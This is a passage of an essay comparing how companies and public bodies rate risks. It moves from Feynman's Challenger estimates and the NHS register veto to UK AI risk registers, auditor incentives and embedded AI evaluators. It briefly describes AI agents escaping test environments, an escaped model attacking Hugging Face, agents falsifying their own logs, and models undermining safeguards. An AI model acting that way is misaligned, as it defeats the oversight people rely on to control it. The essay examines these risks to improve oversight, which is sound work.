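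Feynman made his own estimate from test records. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He allowed for one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so the chance of such a failure is 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known faults that nobody had yet fixed.

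NASA's managers defended their figure by arguing that past rocket failures were on unmanned flights. About 1 in 25 rocket launches had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA wrote in a document that the probability of success for a manned vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

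The shuttle's record couldn't settle the argument in 1986. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before that launch, but the chance of such a run was 79% even if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right. By the programme's end in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

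The managers could also maintain their low figure because NASA kept changing what counted as a failure. At first it followed the practice of the Federal Aviation Administration, which treats a cracked turbine blade as a failure and requires two sample engines to run for twice the certified time without a crack. When inspectors found cracked blades after as little as 1,375 seconds, adjusted to full power, NASA set the limit at that time, and later tests found cracks even earlier. Eventually it counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. An AI developer would be doing much the same thing if it redefined a danger threshold after its model had reached it.

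Officials treated the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets in a similar way. One of these seals failed on Challenger. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal by a third of its radius. An experiment suggested that a seal would fail only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning that nobody understood how they worked.

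He offered two explanations for the managers' estimate. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep its funding, or they may have sincerely believed the number because they had so little contact with their own engineers. He didn't have evidence to choose between them. He was more definite about the launch schedule. Engineers often couldn't work fast enough to meet the original safety criteria, so NASA altered the criteria, with apparently logical arguments each time, so that flights could go ahead.

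Pressure from above doesn't have to corrupt a rating if somebody has the job of trying to prove it wrong. The NASA group that checked the shuttle's flight software did much better under the same funding pressure. It included an independent team that tested each program as if it were a customer looking for faults. The group treated any error found at that stage as serious, and had found such errors only about six times. Feynman saw no sign that it had gradually lowered its standards, although managers had recently suggested cutting back its expensive tests.

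### The NHS transition register

Officials can also keep a high rating and stop outsiders from seeing it. In 2010 the British government planned to reorganise the National Health Service (NHS) in England, and the Department of Health kept a "transition risk register" for the change. John Healey, an opposition MP, asked for a copy in November 2010, and a journalist, Nicholas Cecil, later asked for the department's strategic risk register. The department refused both requests.

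The law lets a department withhold information about how it is forming policy, but only if secrecy serves the public interest better than disclosure. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the law, found the arguments closely balanced and ordered the Department of Health to release both registers. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Ministerial veto on disclosure of the Department of Health's Transition Risk Register* (2012) recounts that the department appealed to a tribunal and called Gus O'Donnell, who had recently run the civil service, as a witness. He argued that publication would have a "chilling effect", meaning that officials would write less frankly.

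The tribunal agreed that officials needed a safe space to develop policy, and let the department keep the strategic register private. But it ruled unanimously that the department should have released the transition register. People were very worried about the reforms, and the register would have shown whether the government understood the risks, and what it planned to do about them. It might have reassured the public or justified their alarm, and either way it would have better informed the debate.

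The tribunal found no evidence that disclosure made officials less candid. It noted that researchers at University College London had found little sign of this after other disclosures. The government also had not shown that officials became less frank after it had to release reviews of its identity card scheme. The Commissioner added that other registers, including one on expanding Heathrow Airport, had become public without any evidence of the damage the department feared.

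This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because unwritten warnings leave no trace. A better test would compare a department's registers before and after a forced release and look for milder wording or fewer red ratings. Even in theory, publication could make officials either more or less candid. The official in the earlier example loses 1 unit by giving a high rating and 30 if a disaster follows a low one. Headlines after publication might double the first loss. If written proof of complacency also raised the second loss to 90, a high rating would be the better choice once the chance of disaster exceeded 2.2%, instead of 3.3%, and the official would become more candid. If it raised the second loss only to 40, the threshold would be 5%, and the official would become less candid.

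Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, vetoed the release on 8 May 2012. He argued that if officials expected regular disclosure, they would change the form and content of registers in ways that harmed good government. He also expected sensational reporting, a point the tribunal had rejected because the register contained only the sort of risks a competent department would list. Lansley told Parliament that the veto represented the view of the Cabinet (Parallel Parliament, 2012).

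Under the government's policy, ministers should use the veto only in exceptional cases, where disclosure would damage Cabinet government or the collective responsibility of ministers. The Commissioner concluded that the case met none of these criteria. The legal news service Out-Law reports that the department didn't think an appeal would have helped it keep the register secret.

Blame avoidance is a plausible but unproven motive. BBC News' *NHS risk register veto 'unjustified'* reports that a leaked 2010 draft warned that the cost of family doctors' care could rise and that ministers could lose financial control of the NHS. Opponents would have quoted both warnings. But the reforms had become law in March, so by May the veto could no longer protect the bill. Ministers may have been more worried about future requests for registers, or about being held to these warnings later.

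If Lansley was right about candour, registers that officials write for publication are likely to be milder than the private versions. The draft was frank, and the people who wrote it probably didn't expect the public to read it.

### What went wrong before Covid-19

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Assessors had relied too much on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic, and had planned more for coping with the disease than for stopping its spread. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) acknowledges that the worst-case scenario was based on influenza. The 2017 National Risk Register put expected deaths from other new infectious diseases at up to 100, but Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

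Blame avoidance doesn't explain this error well. The government had rated pandemic influenza among the country's most serious risks for years, so it was willing to publish an alarming rating. The inquiry put more weight on groupthink among advisers and a lack of outside challenge.

It also found too little connection between the risk assessment and the plans. Unlike a capability threshold in a developer's framework, a high rating in the national register doesn't trigger particular safeguards. A department can therefore call a risk catastrophic without spending much on it, and a high rating is weaker evidence of what the department will do.

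A lead department still owns each risk in the national assessment and scores its likelihood and impact. That department may have to answer for the disaster if it happens, so it has the mixed incentives that Hood's theory describes. Expert panels with independent chairs now review the scores. The government has also run its largest ever pandemic exercise and given the Cabinet Office a stronger role in emergencies that affect the whole system. It rates the impact of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen as catastrophic and puts the chance of one within five years at 5% to 25%.

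The bodies that would have to respond don't automatically carry that assessment over to their own registers. In March 2026 the board of NHS England asked how its emergency preparations corresponded to its registers, since cyber risk was on its strategic register and pandemic risk wasn't. NHS England explained that the national register covers the whole country, while its own registers focus on the organisation. On that approach, a pandemic could fill the hospitals without being a strategic risk to the body that runs the health service. The ISO definition of risk presents the same difficulty, because it centres on an organisation's own objectives.

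### How the UK records AI risk

AI first appeared in the National Risk Register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor, and critics said at the time that ministers didn't know how to respond to it. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), was published on 14 July and is the public version of a classified assessment. It has 95 entries, counting linked scenarios. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) separates acute risks, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, from chronic risks, which cause damage over many years. Acute risks get scores for likelihood and impact, but AI gets no scores because it is a chronic risk.

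The details on AI are in a companion document from July 2025, the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 risks. One of them, the use of end-to-end encryption, has no published assessment because officials are still reviewing the analysis. The AI entry concentrates on frontier models and covers cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud, biased decisions and lost jobs. A diagram adds that frontier AI may help someone design biological weapons, but the entry doesn't mention loss of control.

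The government's reason for leaving out scores is that estimates of probability and impact work less well for risks that are systemic and long-lasting. That is fair for AI's effect on employment. It is less convincing for a catastrophe that happens on a particular day. The government treats climate change as chronic too, but it also scores floods and heatwaves as acute risks. AI has only some of the equivalent entries:

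| Category of systemic risk from frontier AI | Related acute risk in the national register |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | Attacks with these weapons |
| Cyber offence | Several kinds of cyberattack |
| Harmful manipulation | Interference in democracy, new in 2026 |
| Loss of control | None in the guide |

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis replied for the Cabinet Office that the government keeps all risks under review and already treats AI as a chronic risk (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The guide published five months later doesn't list loss of control among the new risks.

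The register rates the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of all other risks over five. Anyone scoring the risk of a model escaping human control would have to decide which period applies, because there may be no human attacker behind the escape. A 5% to 25% chance works out at about 1% to 6% a year over five years, but 3% to 13% a year over two. The same score would therefore mean more than twice the annual likelihood if assessors used the two-year period.

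Anyone who fears blame has a reason to leave a risk unscored, because no later event can then prove the score wrong. But a risk may also go unscored because nobody knows the right number, a difficulty developers face too. The 2026 guide partly addresses this by requiring the owners of acute risks to show how AI makes those risks worse. An AI-assisted cyberattack could then raise the score of an existing entry, although readers couldn't easily tell how much of the score was due to AI.

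The government has also published more extreme scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five ways AI might develop. One combines rapid economic growth with widespread job losses and "severe risks", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). *AI Scenarios 2030* opens by stating that it is not government policy. That status allows more freedom to describe alarming possibilities, but it also means that no minister has accepted ownership of any of those risks.

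Lower down the public sector, a register can list having too little AI as a risk. NHS England lists the risk of an "innovation freeze" if it can't meet new rules for medical devices that use AI. This is a legitimate risk to a health service, but a count of AI entries across government registers would group it with entries about dangerous models.

### Owners without authority

A risk owner needs accountability and authority. The Cabinet Office says lead departments own national risks because they have the most relevant expertise, relationships and "levers". The published AI entry doesn't name an owner, but the closest candidate is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for the AI Security Institute.

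The Chronic Risks Analysis lists the institute as an example of a mitigation. The institute is mainly a source of assurance, because it tests advanced models and advises governments on the risks. It has no legal power to stop a release. The analysis also says that the mitigations it lists may not represent current policy, so the list is not a reliable record of working controls.

The department also promotes AI as a source of economic growth. Asked in early 2026 whether risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described an institute that works with security experts and companies while ensuring that AI delivers on its potential for British growth. In another answer, Narayan wrote that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative effects on national security. The natural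 owner of the risk from AI companies' products would therefore be a minister who wants those companies to invest in Britain. The imaginary developer's chief product officer has a similar conflict of interest but, unlike the minister, can withdraw the model.

A public body that owns a risk but has no power over it might avoid giving a high rating so that it isn't asked what it intends to do, or it might give one to argue for new powers. This makes its ratings harder to interpret, whether they are high or low.

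Other governments divide the work differently. In the United States, a 2022 law ordered an assessment of risks that could seriously set back human civilisation. RAND, a research organisation, completed it for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024, with AI as one of six hazards. That department can't stop a company from releasing a model either. The European Commission can evaluate models and fine developers, so it has much more of the authority a risk owner needs, at least over general-purpose models on the European market.

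### Companies and public bodies compared

| | Frontier developer | Public body |
|---|---|---|
| What a high rating costs | Safeguards, delays and lost sales | Criticism of ministers, pressure to spend, or an admission that nobody has control |
| What a high rating gains | Sometimes publicity; protection if an accident follows | Support for a bid for money or powers; proof that officials gave a warning |
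| Who sees the rating | Mostly insiders, with summaries for regulators and the public | Officials; the public for some national risks, and sometimes for others after a legal request |
| Who can challenge it | The board, auditors, and outsiders with the company's consent or a legal power | Expert panels, audit offices, Parliament, and courts or tribunals |
| What happens after an error | Fines, lawsuits and lost customers | An inquiry, resignations and new procedures, often years later |

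The difference in the last row may be the largest. A company can go bankrupt after a catastrophe, but a government department usually keeps its responsibilities and much of its budget. The individuals involved bear most of the punishment, which is one reason to expect officials to think more about their own exposure than the department's.

Public bodies' ratings are easier to study in one respect, because after a disaster an inquiry can often obtain the internal documents and publish them. Feynman could compare the estimates of managers and engineers because a presidential commission gave him access to both. Outsiders have nothing as complete from inside an AI developer. But the evidence on public bodies consists mostly of single cases that became famous because something went wrong, with no equivalent of the studies that compared banks' ratings of thousands of loans. A good test would compare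 departments' own ratings of their projects just before and just after an outside review, to see whether ratings improve when a reviewer is due. No audit office appears to have published such a comparison.

### Where the contrast breaks down

NASA depended on Congress for money and also charged companies to launch their satellites on the shuttle. A high estimate of the danger could have cost it both sources of income. Its managers therefore had an incentive to keep the estimate low, similar to that of a developer approaching a launch. Knowing that NASA was a public body does little to predict how they would behave.

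State-owned companies face both sets of incentives. The Post Office, which the British government owns, prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches after its Horizon accounting software showed money missing. For years it insisted that the software was reliable. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose serious problems with Horizon. Admitting the faults earlier would have threatened the company's business and embarrassed the ministers who oversaw it.

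The judgment quotes a lawyer's note from August 2013 that bears on the dispute over the NHS register. The Post Office had started weekly calls to share problems with Horizon. The lawyer wrote that he had been told someone had ordered the minutes of one call destroyed, in the belief that the company wouldn't have to disclose what it hadn't written down. This is better evidence of a chilling effect than the tribunal had in 2012, although the Post Office feared disclosure to defendants in criminal cases rather than to a journalist. If the lawyer's information was right, people at a public body removed warnings from the record because outsiders might read them.

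## Ways to keep ratings and control records accurate

A rule that staff must keep minutes would not have done much to stop anyone at the Post Office who was willing to destroy them. Remedies are more likely to work if they change what people gain from an accurate record, or make others likely to find errors. The best evidence comes from polluting factories in western India.

### Taking the choice of auditor away from the company

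Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who measures its pollution on three visits and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could serve a factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose the right to work if they filed an inaccurate report. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and a proper audit would have cost more at most of them, so some auditors presumably never took all the readings.

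Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly chose half of the factories for a new system with four parts:

- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the experimenters picked at random.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was fixed in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
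- An independent agency repeated a random sample of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a recheck was 20%, but not when one would happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to do this, which implies a rate of about 6%. The factories also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

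Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they can't say which of them produced the result. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. A government that copied only the random assignment therefore couldn't count on the same result.

The result could carry over to AI developers only for claims that a second team can measure again, such as how many fictitious security firms pass the imaginary developer's customer checks. Suppose the auditor reports that 20 of 200 fictitious firms passed, and two weeks later a second team finds that 60 of another 200 did. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, so the regulator would have good reason to doubt the auditor. A second team can't remeasure an estimate that a catastrophe has a 0.06% chance of happening in a year.

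Rechecks would also have to be more frequent for AI audits than in Gujarat. A Gujarat audit team could serve up to 15 factories a year. If it falsified five reports, and each had a 20% chance of a recheck, there would be a 67% chance of at least one being rechecked. An AI auditor might have only one client, and a 20% recheck rate would then miss a false report four times out of five. To deter that auditor equally well, the regulator would have to recheck about two audits in three.

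The factories presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to see accurate readings and punish bad ones. AI developers would need to expect the same, and it is doubtful that they would under laws that mostly require disclosure. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified auditors with no ties to the company, and there are few of them in AI.

A developer could fairly object that it should decide who sees its secrets. As a compromise, it could be allowed to reject an auditor for a stated security reason but not to choose the replacement. Someone would still have to run the pool of auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That body could assign auditors, but if the three companies controlled its budget, it would have a conflict of interest too. Duflo and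 colleagues knew of no law that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, even after the accounting scandals and financial crisis of the 2000s, so developers and audit firms would probably resist such a law.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Banks' estimates of trading risk have a simple test that needs no auditor's judgement. A bank should exceed its stated daily loss on only 1% of trading days, or an average of 2.5 times in 250 trading days, which is about a year. The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules for banks, sorts the results into three zones:

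| Days in 250 with a loss above the stated figure | Zone | What follows |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | Nothing |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | The bank usually needs more capital, and the increase grows with each extra day |
| 10 or more | Red | The regulator presumes that the model is wrong, and the increase is at its largest |

The test can err in both directions. A bank with a perfectly accurate model has an 11% chance of landing outside the green zone through bad luck. If the true rate is 2% of days, twice what the bank claims, the bank still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. These error rates are tolerable for a test that is repeated every year.

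Catastrophes are far too rare for this, and even one would be unacceptable. The imaginary developer tolerates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, so it would take 2,500 years to reach an expected total of 2.5 catastrophes. Ten developers with the same tolerance who pooled their records would still need 250 years.

A developer can instead forecast events that happen often, such as failures of a single control. The imaginary developer could claim that its misuse classifiers run on every route to the model on at least 99% of days, and test this by having software send a known dangerous request down each route every morning. The Basel zones would then apply unchanged, so five or more failed days in 250 would prompt an investigation. This test takes little effort, and it would probably have exposed a gap like Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic within a day, provided that it covered the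 contractors' route. However, it shows only that the classifiers are running, and a skilled attacker may still get past them.

Near misses give information about the later steps of a scenario. Suppose the developer expects one agent per quarter to escape from its test environment, but four do. If nothing else in the estimate has changed, the residual risk of an attack by an escaped model is four times the recorded figure.

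Near-miss counts depend on people reporting them. A company that looks harder will find more near misses, and if it punishes teams for high counts, they will report fewer even when just as many occur. To estimate how many go unreported, the company could plant some incidents itself. If staff report only 10 of 50 planted escapes, the true number of real ones may be about five times the number in the log. The company should also judge a team by how close its forecast was to the actual count, since a team that predicted four escapes and had four understands its control better than one that predicted none and reported one.

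### Checking each incident against the register

Developers already investigate serious incidents, but an investigation usually asks why the model or the control failed. Whether the register had given a fair picture beforehand is a separate question, and it takes much less work to answer. Someone other than the risk owner should take a copy of the register saved before the incident, because people may have edited the live version since, and ask:

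| Question | What a bad answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Was the risk listed? | The search for risks was too narrow, so similar risks may be missing too |
| How was it rated? | If it was rated low, other ratings that rest on the same evidence need another look |
| Which control was credited with reducing it? | The control was off, had a gap in its coverage or was weaker than its entry implied |
| When did anyone last test that control? | The rating depended on old evidence, or on its operator's word |

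An outsider reviewing the attack on Hugging Face has to use OpenAI's published framework in place of its risk register. The framework listed loss of control as a category but put the sandbox under insider threats. It included the sandbox and continuous monitoring as controls, but gave no risk rating and no date for the last test of either control. An outsider can therefore answer at most two of the four questions, while someone inside OpenAI could probably answer all four in an afternoon.

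*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) summarises OpenAI's rules for investigations, published in September, for a Chinese business audience. Researchers must look for the origin of the misbehaviour by rerunning parts of the training with selected changes. Staff can apply to see the original transcripts, and OpenAI should publish the conclusions when the investigation ends. The company also wants to store agents' records so that nobody can alter them, which would help with agents that falsify their own logs. The summary doesn't mention any comparison with earlier risk ratings.

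One incident may be bad luck, so the answers become more useful as they accumulate. If most of the controls that failed over two years had not been tested in the six months before they failed, the company should change its testing schedule. If risks rated "low" cause as many incidents as risks rated "medium", the ratings aren't separating the two. However, the exercise examines only risks that have already caused something visible, so a company that directed all its effort to them would neglect biological weapons, for which it may have no incidents.

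### Rules for changing a rating

Some remedies apply to the record itself. No one appears to have tested them in experiments on risk registers, so the argument for them relies on evidence from other fields and on failures they would have caught.

**Someone other than the owner sets the rating.** At the imaginary developer, the chief risk officer would set it, and the chief product officer could attach a written disagreement. Griffin and Tang's study of a credit rating agency, cited by Duflo and colleagues, supports this. The agency's surveillance team, which monitored products after they were rated, judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The drawback is that the developer needs a second group of people who understand the models. They will also depend on the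 owner for much of their information, so they need direct access to test results.

**The company fixes the criteria before it sees the evidence.** In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses any risks. A developer will sometimes have good reason to change the criteria, and should then rate its current models under both the old and new versions and record both results. Outsiders also need to be able to measure the criterion. In late November, OpenAI proposed basing limits on model ability partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calculates its published perplexity values with internal code, so nobody else can verify them, and its chief scientist concedes that laboratories' values are hard to compare.

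**Evidence should have an expiry date.** Evidence about a model goes out of date faster than evidence about the systems around it, so it should expire sooner. Refusal test results might expire with each new model or after three months, monitoring test results after a year, and a review of the launch committee after two years. Gomez and colleagues note that model audits delay releases the most, but that many developers already use outside model evaluations before launch, so the extra delay may be modest.

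When a control's test result expires, the rating has to change, or people will ignore the expiry date. The company could double the control's assumed miss rate until someone repeats the test. Removing the control from the rating would be too harsh, because a control that worked last month probably still works. The company will be tempted to extend the date instead of raising the miss rate, so an extension should need the same approval as a lower rating.

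**Every reduction has a dated reason.** The entry should show whether the danger, the controls, the evidence or the criteria changed. Suppose the imaginary developer tightens its customer checks after 30% of the fictitious firms passed:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Residual likelihood reduced from 0.19% to 0.04% a year, 4 December 2026 |
| Reason | Stronger control: staff now visit each security firm before approving it |
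| Evidence | 18 of 300 fictitious firms passed an unannounced test; the miss rate is probably below 9% |
| Criteria | Unchanged |
| Set by | Chief risk officer |
| Disagreement | A threat analyst thinks criminals could buy a real security firm |
| Evidence expires | 4 March 2027 |

If the test expired without a replacement, the assumed miss rate would double from 6% to 12% and the residual risk would rise to about 0.08%. That is still within the tolerance, so the company would get a warning before it had to stop selling.

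A rule that makes ratings hard to lower can also make people reluctant to raise them. An owner who suspects a problem may wait for proof because a higher rating could take months to reverse. Provisional increases would help, since anyone could raise a rating at once and the increase would lapse after 60 days unless the evidence supported it.

**Some tests come without warning.** If the accounts team knows that 300 fictitious applications will arrive in the first week of December, it will be unusually careful that week. This rule has the best evidence, because unannounced tests were part of the Gujarat package. Poorly planned tests can do harm. A simulated theft of model weights might lead staff to shut down real systems or call the police, so a few people outside the tested team have to know about the test and be able to stop it.

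### Publishing late or in part

The dispute over the NHS register was about whether officials would write less frankly for the public. Delaying publication partly addresses this concern. In the earlier invented example, a high rating caused an official only 0.1 units of trouble in a private register, and publication could raise the trouble from a wrongly low rating to 90. If the register is published a year later, when headlines would do less harm, the official may face close to both figures. A high rating is then the safer choice once the chance of disaster exceeds about 0.1%, compared with 3.3% in the original example. Delay works only if officials still care about their reputations when the register is published.

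A year is a long time to wait before publishing an AI control failure, because the developer would have released about three major models by then and readers would learn about safeguards that no longer exist. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. A similar fixed period would suit control failures, because it gives the company time to fix the problem and a reason not to take longer.

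A developer could immediately publish each risk's rating and the reasons for any reduction, while withholding how a control works. The 90-day delay should also apply to the dates of the last tests, because an entry reading "never tested" can show attackers where to look. The developer could publish in advance a list of the categories of information it will withhold, and let an outsider check each omission against it. It shouldn't decide case by case, because it will tend to treat embarrassing facts as sensitive.

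In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants outside evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Both companies have since signed agreements, but the terms differ greatly.

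Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Without customer data, METR would find it hard to judge how well monitoring works on real traffic, although it could still compare the total number of exchanges with the number the classifiers processed.

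SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, is another of Anthropic's evaluators, but it is reviewing only one chapter of the August risk report and needs approval to publish. The problem with Accenture, a consulting company, is its business ties to Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

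OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look for models that try to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors.
- METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed.
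- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

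| | Gujarat experiment | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | Chance | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Who pays | A central pool | Unclear; Anthropic has discussed pilots in which non-profits use their own money | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Independent recheck | 20% chance, unannounced | None announced | None announced |
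| Who sees the full findings | The regulator | Anthropic; the public sees a version with limited redactions | OpenAI and the board committee |

Neither arrangement has the features that the Gujarat experiment tested. Taking no fee removes one source of bias, but an evaluator that wants to return next year still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal messages and that Apollo can talk freely only to approved employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)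 is harsher, although the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it hears in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is a serious limit for anyone checking a register. If an engineer mentioned that nobody had ever tested a particular control, Apollo would find it difficult to establish independently that no test had happened, though it could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Thezvi also complains that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That is largely right, but Transluce will be able to read OpenAI's safety documentation, and the quality of its tests affects many ratings.

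Staff may also hesitate to talk to assessors. OpenAI recently fired three safety employees, reportedly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, their former colleagues have a new reason to be careful about what they share.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, noting that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people could still do a lot by sampling. They might choose ten controls at random from the register each quarter and ask for the latest test of each. Random selection would also stop the company from steering them towards its best work.

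All of this is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links its programme to the White House accord, which has no legal force. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked draft of a federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would bar American states from requiring independent evaluations. If the account is accurate, Anthropic was inviting evaluators in while trying to stop states from making that access compulsory.

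### Safety cases before training runs

OpenAI wants developers to write safety documentation before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Safety cases traditionally support a decision to put a system into use. Requiring one for training makes sense when a model can attack another company before anyone releases it.

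The proposal includes several of the rules above. As 卜 explains, a second team member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. A newly found flaw that undermines the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run, so the case can expire before its next review.

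By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It had also rebuilt its research systems so that frontier models train without live internet access, and it uses teams of its strongest models to try to break out. It acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a training safety case, a dissenting report or a count of vetoes. Transluce may see some of the documents, but it can't publish results about internal-only models, including any still in training.

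A safety case can be approved without being read, as the Nimrod's was by its independent adviser. A dissenting report would help only if its writer had time to examine the evidence and didn't depend on the training team for promotion. The leaders with vetoes also work for a company that wants the run to finish. A veto would be easy to defend soon after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, but harder after a year without one. In November OpenAI suggested that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards at each capability threshold, but didn't say who would enforce this.

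David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, doubts that rules are enough and argues in an essay that the industry also has to change its culture. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes the essay and adds that determined people can game any rule. This warning is fair, especially for safety cases, because a skilled writer can make a weak argument look thorough. But the Gujarat experiment is evidence that better rules can help even when the people stay the same. Some auditors worked for factories under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the factory hadn't chosen them, their fee didn't depend on its goodwill and someone might repeat the measurement.
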